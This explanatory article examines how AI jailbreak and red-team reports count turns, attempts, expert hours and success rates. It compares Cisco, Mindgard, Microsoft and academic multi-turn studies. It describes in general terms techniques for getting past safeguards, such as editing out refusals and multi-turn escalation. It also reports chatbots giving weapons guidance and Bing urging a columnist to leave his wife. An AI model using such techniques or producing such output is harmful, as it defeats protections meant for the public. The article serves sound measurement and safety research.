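# Conversation length in AI red-team and jailbreak reports: what counts as extended, and how it changes the reported severity

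## What are turns, attempts and expert hours?

In red-teaming, people or programs test an AI model by trying to make it fail, before or after its release. With chat models, they usually look for answers that the developer wants the model to withhold, such as help with a weapon or a fraud. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and some add separate programs that monitor the conversation and stop harmful output. A jailbreak is an input or a conversation that gets the model to produce what these safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain.

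The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, says the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tried. Hearing that someone broke a model is therefore not very informative unless you also know how much effort it took. People state that effort in turns, messages, queries, attempts or hours, or with a word like "extended", which they have used for very different lengths. Some severity ratings also depend on how much effort was needed.

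### What the model receives

A chat model appears to remember how the conversation began because the software sends it the whole conversation so far with each new message, and the model generates its next reply from all of that text. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its programming interface as stateless by default, meaning the programmer must send the full history with every request. A newer feature, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers keep the history so the programmer sends only the latest message.

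Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing attacks that run over several turns, write the mechanism as

r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1})

where M is the model, q_t the user's message at turn t, r_t the reply, and H_{t−1} the list of all earlier messages and replies. The sixth reply thus depends on five earlier exchanges as well as on the sixth message. A request that the model would refuse as an opening line may get a different response at that point.

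The history is only text, and whoever sends it can change it. A tester who gets a refusal can delete the message and the refusal together and write a new message in the same place. The next request then holds no trace of the refusal. Earlier replies in the history need not even have come from the model, as Anthropic tells programmers. Some studies rule this kind of editing out. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave human testers an ordinary chat window with no means of altering what the model had already written. (All nine authors list Scale AI, a company that does commercial red-teaming, as their affiliation.)

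### Turns, messages and queries

A turn, or "exchange", is one user message and the model's reply to it. A message is one side's contribution, so six turns make twelve messages. Usage varies. Anthropic's interface reference has the phrase "user and assistant conversational turns", which counts each side's message as a turn, so a "ten-turn conversation" can contain ten user messages or five, depending on the definition.

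A query is one request to the model that returns a reply, whether or not the exchange is kept in the saved transcript. Query totals are hard to compare across papers because automated attacks involve several models: a target, often a second model that writes the attacker's messages, and a third that scores the replies. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports an average of 7.9 queries per successful jailbreak for its own method. That figure includes calls to the target and to a small model that repairs badly formatted output, but not calls to the models that score the result. The totals for the rival methods in the same comparison include calls to the attacking model.

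In a single-turn test, each prompt gets one reply and the conversation ends. In a multi-turn test, the tester can read the reply, answer it and continue. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study from the security vendor Cisco, makes the same distinction between one attacker prompt with one model response and a conversation in which the attacker can adapt across turns.

A single-turn attack can still involve several attempts. One single-turn method in *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) lets an attacking program query the target up to five times and improve its prompt after each refusal. The paper's multi-turn methods get one conversation of at most five turns. The attacker uses the target's earlier replies in both cases, but the target receives the earlier exchanges only in the multi-turn conversation.

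### Attempts, retries and budgets

An attempt is one fresh try at a goal, which is a particular thing the tester wants from the model. The tester can make a new attempt by opening a new conversation or by resampling the reply. Resampling can change the result because most chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal the first time and an answer the second.

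Deleting and rewriting a message leaves the rest of the conversation in place, so it is best counted as a retry within an attempt. After every reply, the *MT-JailBench* software has separate options to advance to the next turn, retry the current turn with a revised message, roll back to the first or another earlier turn, or stop.

The turn budget is the maximum number of turns a test allows before recording that the model resisted. The budget alone is a poor measure of how hard the tester tried, since five turns with unlimited retries allow far more work than five turns with none. Zhang and colleagues therefore set separate limits for turns, retries, total interactions with the target and the number of different strategies sampled. *Not All Turns Matter* allows five turns and one attempt per harmful request. Li and colleagues limited time instead of turns. Each tester had 30 minutes, and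 up to three testers could try the same goal without seeing each other's notes.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials. A failure is a trial in which the model gave the tester what the safeguards should have blocked. The rate can be ambiguous because a "trial" may be a prompt, a conversation or a goal.

*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes the attack success rate as typically the proportion of attempts that succeed, though the definition may vary across studies. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that the name is misleading, because published rates usually give the fraction of goals the attacker met, regardless of how many attacks that took.

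A rate by goal needs a rule for turning several tries into one verdict. The strictest is one-shot: the model gives one reply, and that reply decides. Under the most generous rule the goal counts as met if at least one of K tries works. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1% and K at 392, that comes to 98%. The number 392 comes from a paper by Huang and colleagues, later examined by Chouldechova and colleagues, that reported 89% for a new method against 31% for an older one. For the new method, Huang and colleagues drew 392 replies to each request (eight under each of 49 settings of the model) and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one to judge. For the older method, they judged one reply per request. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them cannot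 show that the new method is better.

The labels are not much help either. Researchers have used "Top-1" both for a rule under which a different attack may succeed on each goal and for the score of the single best attack across all goals. Li and colleagues report a combined score for six automated attacks that counts a goal as met if any of the six works. They say so plainly, but a reader who mistook that score for the strength of one attack would be badly misled.

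The unit can also change within one study. Conley and Chang count prompts in their single-turn tests (30,090) and attacks in their multi-turn tests (6,986 across 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 per conversation). If exactly one attack succeeded in each conversation, the success rate would be about 21% by attack and 100% by conversation.

### Who decides that the model failed

Every success rate also depends on a judge, the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as a failure. The judge may be a human reader, a program that searches for set phrases, or another language model given scoring instructions. In Li and colleagues' main tests, the human testers rated their own jailbreaks, then a human reviewer checked them, and then a language model did. For the automated attacks, a language model filtered the results before people reviewed them. Conley and Chang used the success labels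 already in Cisco's data and did not judge the conversations again.

Judges make two kinds of mistake. They miss real failures, and they flag harmless replies. Chouldechova and colleagues show how both feed into the result. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a study can expect to measure is

(share of real failures caught) × α + (share of harmless replies flagged) × (1 − α)

In their example, two models both fail half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge catches 90% of the first model's real failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless replies, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference.

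Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. The same researchers cite an experiment by Andriushchenko and colleagues with two older Claude models. The success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

In multi-turn tests, testers also have to choose whether to give the judge only the latest reply or the whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues allow for both. The choice matters when the harmful content is spread over several replies, none of which would look like a failure alone.

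### Expert time

Expert time is the number of hours a skilled tester spends finding a working jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute uses it to compare safeguards. Its red-teamers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one system and over 7 hours for another, released six months later. The Institute counted the time until the attack got the system to comply at a high rate with requests about biological misuse. It cautions that this does not measure whether the answers were accurate or useful to a novice. In the 10-minute case, the testers used a weakness that was already public, so the figure excludes the time spent discovering it.

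Reported hours also depend on which attempts are counted. For their main tests, Li and colleagues give the average length of a successful attack, which ran from 12.6 to 17.3 minutes depending on the defence. That average excludes failed attempts, and the 30-minute limit keeps it low. In a separate experiment with 43 biology questions, they lifted the limit and stopped after the team had worked a combined 240 hours. The average successful submission took 20.5 minutes. At that pace, one success on every question would take less than 15 hours in total, so nearly all of the 240 hours must have gone into other work, presumably mostly failed attempts.

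### One session, counted nine ways

In an invented example, a tester wants a single answer that the model should refuse to give. She abandons three conversations without getting it, then gets it in a fourth. The saved transcript of the fourth conversation has six exchanges, with the answer in the sixth. The model also refused three of her messages in that conversation, and each time she deleted the message and wrote another in its place. The first three conversations were the same size, each with six remaining exchanges and three deleted ones. The whole session took 40 minutes.

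| Unit | Count | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the successful transcript | 6 | |
| Visible messages in that transcript | 12 | 6 × 2 |
| Queries in the successful conversation | 9 | 6 + 3 deleted |
| Queries in the whole session | 36 | 9 × 4 |
| Attempts (conversations) | 4 | |
| Expert time | 40 minutes | |
| Success rate by query | about 3% | 1 of 36 |
| Success rate by conversation | 25% | 1 of 4 |
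| Success rate by goal | 100% | 1 of 1 |

Every line is correct. A reader who has only the winning transcript sees six exchanges and no trace of the other 30 queries.

The 25% success rate is somewhat unreliable because the tester stopped at her first success. The rate is therefore one divided by the number of conversations she needed, and a lucky first conversation would have given the same model a rate of 100%. If she had timed only the conversation that worked, she would have reported about 10 minutes instead of 40, assuming all four took equally long.

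A turn budget of five per conversation would have changed the result, because she would never have reached the sixth exchange. The test would have recorded four conversations in which the attack failed, for a success rate of 0% by both conversation and goal.

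## How many exchanges have testers and companies called an extended conversation?

Testers, companies and reporters have used "extended", "prolonged", "persistent" and "long" for single conversations of five to about 25 exchanges. Often they give no length. The main official texts call for testing AI systems against attack, but none sets a number of turns, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted. These texts are the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, its draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, and Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act.

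### One set of tests, described as long and as short

Cisco's tests of November 2025 show how loosely "extended" and "prolonged" are used. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They wrote that such models could not maintain their safeguards "across extended interactions", and they wanted tests of whether a model withstands "prolonged adversarial pressure". Infosecurity Magazine's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Weaknesses in Open-Weight LLM Models* reports that the tests consisted of 499 simulated conversations, each of five to ten exchanges.

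Reporters gave opposite impressions of how much persistence those conversations took. Help Net Security titled its article *How attackers use patience to push past AI guardrails*, and VentureBeat wrote of "conversational persistence". But Euronews' *Most safety precautions for AI tools can be bypassed* (2025) said "a few simple prompts" were enough, and its headline said the attacks could succeed "within a few minutes".

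Patience and minutes are not very good measures for these tests, because a language model wrote the attacker's messages. No person had to stay patient, and the time a program takes is a poor guide to how long a person would need. For people, the best comparison is probably Li and colleagues' testers, whose successful jailbreaks averaged between five and six messages and about a quarter of an hour. That is longer than "a few minutes", but it hardly requires unusual stamina.

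Cisco ran the tests with a product it sells, and both descriptions suit a security vendor. Calling the attack prolonged helps sell tools that simulate long attacks, while saying it took a few prompts helps sell extra protection because it implies that the models' own safeguards are weak.

In their May 2026 report on 15 proprietary models, Conley and Chang mostly used a different word, "iterative", which means that the attacker reads the reply and adapts, however long the conversation is. They also warned that their test prompts may under-represent "long-horizon" failures, so they evidently did not consider their own conversations especially long.

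### The five-turn reports of July 2026

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco researchers had bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained information about biological weapons. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* and a Digital Trends article retold the story and gave the same five-turn figure. Both also cite Amy Chang, Cisco's head of AI threat and security research, as saying that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

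"Within five" is an upper limit, so some of the conversations may have been shorter. Chang's remark makes the attacker sound determined, but The Next Web drew the opposite lesson from the same number, concluding that the gap between how a model should behave and how it does is "measured in sentences".

The five-turn finding may come from the tests in Cisco's May report. The Next Web treats them as the same tests, following the finding with a count of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI and success rates from 8% to 88%. These details match the May report, which gives a range of 7.89% to 88.30%. Digital Trends does not link the finding to that report.

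The May report does not confirm it. Conley and Chang state no turn limit for their tests and mention five turns only when describing other people's studies. They report no result for biological weapons. They tested the underlying models through programming interfaces and cautioned that their results do not describe finished products, which may have content filters and other controls. The July accounts, however, name the products.

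Cisco's team may have run the biological-weapons conversations as part of the same programme or separately for the newspaper. Until Cisco publishes the details, it is safer to treat these as two separate findings: a bypass of three chatbots within five turns, reported without a success rate, and success rates for 15 models, reported without a turn limit.

Mixing them produces a serious error. In the May report, 88% is the rate for a single model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off, across attacks on many subjects. Grok is not one of the three chatbots in the five-turn finding. But The Next Web's headline puts "88%" straight after "bioweapon queries", so a reader would naturally conclude that 88% of attempts to get bioweapon information worked.

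### Why testers so often stop at five or ten

Five turns is a common budget in automated testing. Besides *Not All Turns Matter*, two of the multi-turn studies that Conley and Chang cite report results at that length. The sample settings in *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy*, part of the instructions for the widely used AI red-teaming program Promptfoo, allow a maximum of five turns for three attack methods and ten for two others. The page labels several other settings as defaults but not these limits, though people sometimes call them defaults. Another example on the page uses limits of eight and ten.

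One of the five-turn methods simulates what Promptfoo describes as a "persistent, creative user", so here too persistence means at most five turns in the sample settings. Promptfoo seems to stop there mainly because of expense. It warns that more turns make a test more aggressive but also slower and more costly, and it advises running multi-turn methods on fewer tests. It offers no evidence that real attackers or users give up after the fifth message. Its own example of a multi-turn attack contains six user messages, one more than the sample limit.

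An attack may also take more queries than the turn limit. The sample settings for one method allow five turns and five "backtracks" after refusals. If backtracks do not count as turns, a transcript of five exchanges could have taken ten queries to produce.

### From 15 questions to several months

Microsoft gave one of the earliest public figures in February 2023, soon after it released a chatbot in its Bing search engine and early users published hostile and bizarre replies. In a blog post on 15 February, it said that in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions" Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers that were unhelpful or outside its intended tone. Two days later, Microsoft limited each session to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, counting a user's question and Bing's reply as one turn. On 21 February, after users asked for longer chats,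 it raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day.

Microsoft thus chose five turns as a limit short enough to avoid problems. Less than three years later, Cisco was calling conversations of five to ten exchanges extended. Microsoft wanted to stop the chatbot drifting in tone, while Cisco was trying to make models produce prohibited material, and a limit that prevents drift may do little against someone who starts with a plan. Even so, a reader who knew only the word "extended" would group these conversations together, although the shortest of Cisco's were a third as long as the shortest that worried Microsoft.

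Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reported a longer case in May 2026. *Claude eagerly offers instructions to make explosives used in terrorist attacks* describes a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and states, "Admittedly, this was a long conversation; some twenty five turns." The count is approximate, and Mindgard does not define a turn. If a turn is an exchange, the conversation was at least five times as long as those in the July reports. If each side's message counts as a turn, as in Anthropic's interface reference, the conversation had 12 or 13 exchanges.

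The reports on OpenAI's tests don't say how many exchanges count as extended. Both July accounts of the Wall Street Journal's reporting say OpenAI's internal tests had shown by 2024 that "extended questioning" could draw increasingly dangerous biological guidance from ChatGPT. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, which draws on the same newspaper report, says the company found that ChatGPT could forget its guidelines in "extended conversations". The example that follows, as told, has two exchanges, one request that ChatGPT refused and a second that it answered. The article may have joined a general finding to a famous anecdote that does not illustrate it, but readers cannot tell what length OpenAI had in mind. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, but gave no threshold then either.

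Anthropic has used a much larger scale. In its 2025 report on its safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it estimates that attackers would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. That estimate covers a whole project, which could be spread over many conversations. Thirty queries, for instance, could be six chats of five exchanges each. An attacker could therefore be persistent by Anthropic's measure without having a conversation that Microsoft would have called long.

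| Who | Words used | Length | What the length covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, 2025 | "extended interactions"; "prolonged adversarial pressure" | 5–10 exchanges | One automated conversation |
| Euronews, on the same tests | "a few simple prompts" | 5–10 exchanges | One automated conversation |
| Cisco's Amy Chang, in the July 2026 press reports | A sufficiently persistent user | Within 5 turns | One conversation |
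| Promptfoo | "persistent, creative user" | Up to 5 turns in the sample settings | One automated conversation |
| Microsoft, February 2023 | "long, extended chat sessions" | 15 or more questions | One session with Bing |
| Mindgard, May 2026 | "a long conversation" | About 25 turns | One conversation with Claude |
| OpenAI's internal tests, as the press described them | "extended questioning" | Not given | Not given |
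| Anthropic, 2025 | No single label | Dozens of queries over weeks or months | A whole project |

### Is five exchanges a long chat?

People who call five exchanges prolonged can cite the standard test sets, or benchmarks, that developers use to compare models. Conley and Chang list three prominent ones that are single-turn. HarmBench covers 510 harmful behaviours this way, and AILuminate has more than 43,000 prompts. A five-turn test is five times as long and lets the attacker respond to what the model does.

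They also argue that persistence is about conduct, so someone who keeps asking after the model refuses is persistent even if the conversation is short. This use of the word is sensible, but it requires refusals, and a five-turn conversation might contain four of them or none. Neither July account mentions any refusals along the way, and only one of the five families of multi-turn attack in Cisco's May report is defined by what the attacker does after a refusal. To justify "persistent" on these grounds, a tester would have to say how often the model refused.

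The objection is that benchmarks are a poor standard of comparison because people don't use chatbots the way benchmarks test them. If five exchanges is an ordinary chat, calling it "prolonged" makes the failure seem harder to reach than it was, and readers may assume that normal users would never get that far.

Published records of real conversations allow a rough check. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng et al., 2023) contains a million conversations from a free website where people could try out and compare chatbots. They averaged two turns. *WildChat* (Zhao et al., 2024) contains about a million more, gathered by offering free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for permission to record the chats. These averaged about 2.5 turns. Roughly two in five went beyond a single exchange, and fewer than one in 20 went beyond ten.

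By these figures, five exchanges is about twice the average and longer than most chats, so it is wrong to call it typical, at least for these users. But it is not rare either. Even if somewhat fewer than one in 20 of a million conversations ran past ten turns, twice the length in the July reports, that is still tens of thousands. Microsoft similarly said, when it introduced the five-turn limit, that the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. If those messages include Bing's replies, 50 of them make 25 exchanges, which is about the length of Mindgard's conversation on the longer reading, so it is fair to call that conversation long.

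The average number of exchanges per conversation also hides how many of a model's replies come in long conversations. Suppose nine people ask one question each and a tenth has a conversation of 11 exchanges. The average is two, the same as in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, yet the tenth person received 11 of the 20 replies. Researchers who want to know how many replies a model gives deep into a conversation should count by reply, which will make long conversations look much more common.

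These records are imperfect evidence of ordinary use today. The chats date from 2023 and 2024, and many people on the free trial sites were presumably just trying a chatbot out, which takes only a question or two. Microsoft's users were using a search engine. Someone who relies on a chatbot for a week's work, or for company, probably has longer conversations, but the developers who have those records seldom publish the distribution of lengths.

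A conversation of five exchanges is longer than most, but the data do not support calling it "prolonged" if that word suggests a conversation few users would ever have. The comparison with ordinary users hardly matters for an attacker, since a person who wants something dangerous has every reason to keep sending messages. Conley and Chang make this point when they defend multi-turn testing as the setting in which real attackers operate. The comparison matters more for judging whether someone could run into the failure without trying.

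### Have companies used length as a defence?

A company could respond to an embarrassing result by saying that the conversation was too long or too strange to matter. Few cases are documented, and the clearest is again Bing. In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that most people's chats with Bing were shorter and more focused, and that the length and range of this one might have contributed to the odd replies. Roose conceded that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone, but concluded that it was not ready for human contact. Microsoft also introduced the five-turn limit the day after his article appeared.

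A second case, about copyright, concerns the number of attempts rather than the length of a conversation. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and shown the court examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In a February 2024 filing, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results, and that normal people do not use its products this way. The newspaper's lawyers answered that they had simply used the products to look for evidence of copying. Both sides had a legal interest in how they described the effort. The number of attempts still matters because, if OpenAI's figure was right, the examples proved that copying was possible but were weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would see it.

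In their published replies to the biological-weapons stories of 2026, the companies disputed whether the chatbots' answers were current or useful, objections that would apply equally to an answer given on the first turn. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Herald Business said that the company's safety measures had become "significantly stronger". Earlier in the year, the New York Times had reported on chatbot transcripts that scientists had shared with it. According to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, Google replied that its newer models would refuse some of the more serious prompts. OpenAI said that one example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm, and Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished plausible-sounding text from what a person would need to act.

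The published record of Mindgard's report shows no dispute with Anthropic, and only the tester raised the length of the conversation as a qualification. According to Mindgard's timeline, it found the problem on 7 February 2026 and emailed the details to Anthropic's user-safety address on 17 April. Anthropic replied that day as if the message were a query about a banned account, and linked to an appeals form. Mindgard immediately asked for the report to be sent to the right team, gave notice on 22 April that it would publish, and did so on 5 May. The timeline lists no further response from Anthropic.

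## Do models fail more often when the tester has more turns?

In most studies that ran both single-turn and multi-turn tests, models failed more often in the multi-turn tests. But the increase ranges from about three percentage points to more than 70, and a few models failed less often. The models differ, and many of the tests changed more than the number of turns.

### Cisco's tests of 15 closed models

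In the May 2026 report by Conley and Chang, each of the 15 proprietary models received 2,006 single prompts and, on average, about 466 multi-turn attacks. Attack success rates across the models ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
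| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Five Claude models | 2.19–3.64% | 11.16–16.20% | about +9 to +14 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

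The other two models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, had multi-turn rates of 12.18% and 12.61%, within 15 points of their single-turn rates. The median multi-turn rate for the 15 models was about 16%, far below the 88% that appeared in headlines.

An increase can look large as a ratio but small in percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold and Gemini 3 Pro's fourfold, yet Gemini's rose by more than twice as many percentage points. A model whose rate starts near zero can show a large ratio and still resist most attacks.

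Chance alone cannot explain the large changes. Conley and Chang give an approximate 95% confidence interval for each rate. The usual formula for the margin on either side is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured rate and n the number of trials. Their widest single-turn margin is 2.11 points, for Nova Lite. With 466 attacks, the multi-turn margin for Gemini 3 Pro would be about 4 points.

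The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula assumes that every attack is independent. But the attacks come in groups of about five per "conversation", apparently five approaches to the same goal. If each group counted as a single trial, the margin of error for Gemini would be about 9 points, still far less than its 55-point rise. The five-point gap between the best and worst Claude models, however, could then easily be chance.

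These margins also leave out judging errors. Conley and Chang don't identify the judge or state the turn limit. They call the study a snapshot and warn that more attacks or a model update could change the rankings. They chose difficult prompts, so the rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

Cisco argues in its summary that if no model is safe under repeated attack, companies need protection outside the model. Cisco sells security products, and it says the findings will inform products such as Cisco AI Defense.

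### Why a multi-turn rate can be lower

Conley and Chang do not explain why the Nova models did better in the multi-turn tests. The most likely reason is that the two tests used different prompts. If a multi-turn test opened with the same prompts as the single-turn test and counted a failure on any turn, every prompt that made the model fail in the single-turn test would also make it fail on the first turn of the multi-turn test. Apart from random variation in the replies, the multi-turn failure rate would then be at least as high as the single-turn rate.

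Cisco's team built its prompt collections partly from prompts that already had high success rates. A model that is vulnerable to one of these prompts fails immediately, while an attacker who starts gently may never find the vulnerability.

Attack success also varies by subject. Across all 15 models, 2 of 54 multi-turn attacks about bomb threats succeeded, compared with 46 of 75 about murder. A different mix of subjects could therefore change a model's attack success rate by tens of percentage points, even if the number of turns stayed the same.

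*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) compared attacks written as one prompt with the same attacks spread over a conversation. The average success rate was 21.0% for single prompts and 24.1% for conversations, a much smaller gap than most of Cisco's.

That average combines differences in opposite directions. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single prompt. With GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt, but in a third of cases only the single prompt worked. One possible reason is that a conversation gives the model several chances to refuse.

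*MultiBreak* (2026) found a larger effect for the same harmful requests. In the five categories with the lowest single-turn success rates, success rose by up to 44.8% when the conversation ran to six turns. But these categories had the most room to rise, and chance may have made some of them look unusually safe in the single-turn test. The researchers also grouped conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak needed, so the set may overrepresent conversations that had already worked on some model.

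Extra turns may not help if the attack doesn't suit the model. In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran several automated attack methods with up to ten turns. One method did not get full compliance from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on any of 200 harmful goals, although plain single requests had succeeded 2% of the time.

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, saw a similar reversal with agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They scored how much of a harmful task each agent completed. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, single prompts scored 16.0, a multi-turn method designed for chatbots scored 2.2, and their own multi-turn method, built for agents, scored 32.3. The chatbot method did worse than single prompts on all five models tested.

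These reversals complicate Cisco's case for multi-turn testing. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Amy Chang says that single-turn scores show how a model performs in scenarios attackers don't use. But against Nova Lite, a single prompt worked 64% of the time and a multi-turn attack 29%, so a sensible attacker would use the single prompt.

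### Cisco's tests of eight open-weight models

In Cisco's earlier study, Chang and colleagues found that the rate rose for every model.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | +47.85 | 8.5 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | +73.48 | 6.8 |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | +40.94 | 6.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | +33.32 | 6.2 |
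| Meta Llama 3.3-70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | +70.32 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | +61.58 | 4.4 |
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | +70.81 | 4.2 |
| Google Gemma-3-1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | +10.53 | 1.7 |

The average failure rate rose from 13.11% to 64.21% when the tester had more turns. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as two to ten times, and Cisco and the press have repeated that range, but the paper's own figures give 1.7 to 8.5 times.

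For the single-turn tests, Chang and colleagues sent each model 1,024 prompts drawn at random from Cisco's private collection. For the multi-turn tests, they defined 96 harmful goals and tried five approaches to each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model in 2025, wrote the attacker's messages and scored the replies. They acknowledge that the results may include false positives and false negatives, but do not report having people check the scores.

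The number of conversations is also unclear. The paper reports 499 across all eight models, which would be about 12 for each approach on each model. But one approach has a success rate of 94.78% on Mistral Large-2, which requires at least 115 trials. Either 499 is roughly the number per model, or the percentages count something other than conversations.

Chang and colleagues suggest that Gemma's small increase reflects Google's emphasis on safety. That may be right, but Gemma failed on single prompts more often than the average model in the study, so its basic safeguards were not especially strong. It was also by far the smallest model, so perhaps it could not follow a complicated exchange well enough to give the attacker a usable answer.

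### How to read a success-by-turn curve

A single failure rate for a whole test doesn't show when the failures happened, but a success-by-turn curve does. Let F(k) be the share of all conversations that failed at or before turn k. The hazard at turn k is the number of failures at that turn divided by the number of conversations still unbroken when it began, so it measures the risk for a model that has held out so far.

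Suppose a tester runs 100 conversations and gets 5 failures at the first turn, 10 at the second and 15 at the third.

| Turn | Still unbroken at the start | Failures | F(k) | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 95 | 10 | 15% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 85 | 15 | 30% | 17.6% |

Here the risk per turn more than triples. F(k) alone would not prove this, because it can never go down. It keeps rising even if the risk per turn is constant or falling, as long as some conversations still fail. The two measures are related by

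F(k) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_k)

where h₁ is the hazard at the first turn, h₂ at the second, and so on. If the hazard had stayed at 5%, F(3) would have been about 14%. The remaining 16 points come from the growing risk.

A falling hazard is harder to interpret. If 40 of 100 conversations have a 50% chance of failing at every turn and the other 60 can never fail, then on average 20 fail at the first turn, 10 at the second and 5 at the third. The hazard falls from 20% (20 of 100) to 12.5% (10 of the remaining 80) to about 7% (5 of the remaining 70). No conversation has become safer, but the vulnerable ones tend to fail early, so most of those left cannot fail.

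Some conversations end without a failure because the tester gives up or the turn budget runs out. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse, counts each of these conversations up to its last observed turn and then removes it from the denominator. The Kaplan–Meier method is the standard way to draw the resulting curve.

Leaving out unsuccessful conversations can make one attack look faster than another when the full data don't support that. Wang and colleagues compared an attack method with a variant of it. Among successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original took 5.8 turns on average and the variant took 4.5. When they included the failed attacks, they found no evidence that the variant succeeded sooner or more often.

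A study may also run multi-turn attacks on only some of its prompts. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, ran them only on prompts that the model had resisted in a single-turn test. The success rate for those prompts can differ from the rate for the whole set. If 20% of prompts work immediately and half of the remaining 80% work later, the multi-turn rate is 50% but the overall rate is 60%. Dimino and colleagues also found that continued attacks drew out more severe and more usable disclosures of financial information. Longer tests may therefore affect both the number and the severity of failures.

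### Does the risk per turn rise or fall?

Published results differ, largely because some attackers ask for what they want immediately and others work up to it.

In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) give enough detail to calculate the hazard. They wrote 500 three-turn conversations in which a user describes a serious illness, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor, and asks for help with medication. Eight models received the same messages in the same order, regardless of their replies. A reply counted as unsafe if it gave guidance the user could act on. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and its labels matched those of two physicians 94.3% of the time in a sample of 400 conversations.

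The models gave unsafe replies in 26.4% of conversations at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third, but these percentages include conversations that had already failed. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a fully safe reply, 1,565 (53.7%) failed at the second turn. Of the remaining 1,350, 224 (16.6%) failed at the third. The risk of a first failure therefore roughly doubled at the second turn and fell sharply at the third. The 53.1% figure is about three times the third-turn risk for a conversation with no earlier failure.

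Among conversations that began safely, 24.4% later failed with Grok 4.3 and 96.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the third turn, a larger share of the conversations that had not yet failed therefore came from the stricter models, as in the example with the 60 conversations that never fail. This means the fall does not show that the models became more careful. The follow-up questions also varied in type, so some of the change may come from what the user asked.

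An attacking program in *PsychJail* (2026) had even more of its successes early. Against the open-weight model Gemma-2-9B, its cumulative success rate was 64.27% after one turn, 79.93% after two and 81.22% after three. These figures imply that the chance of success on each turn, if earlier turns had failed, was about 64%, 44% and 6%. The researchers trained the program with a larger reward for succeeding sooner, which partly explains the early successes.

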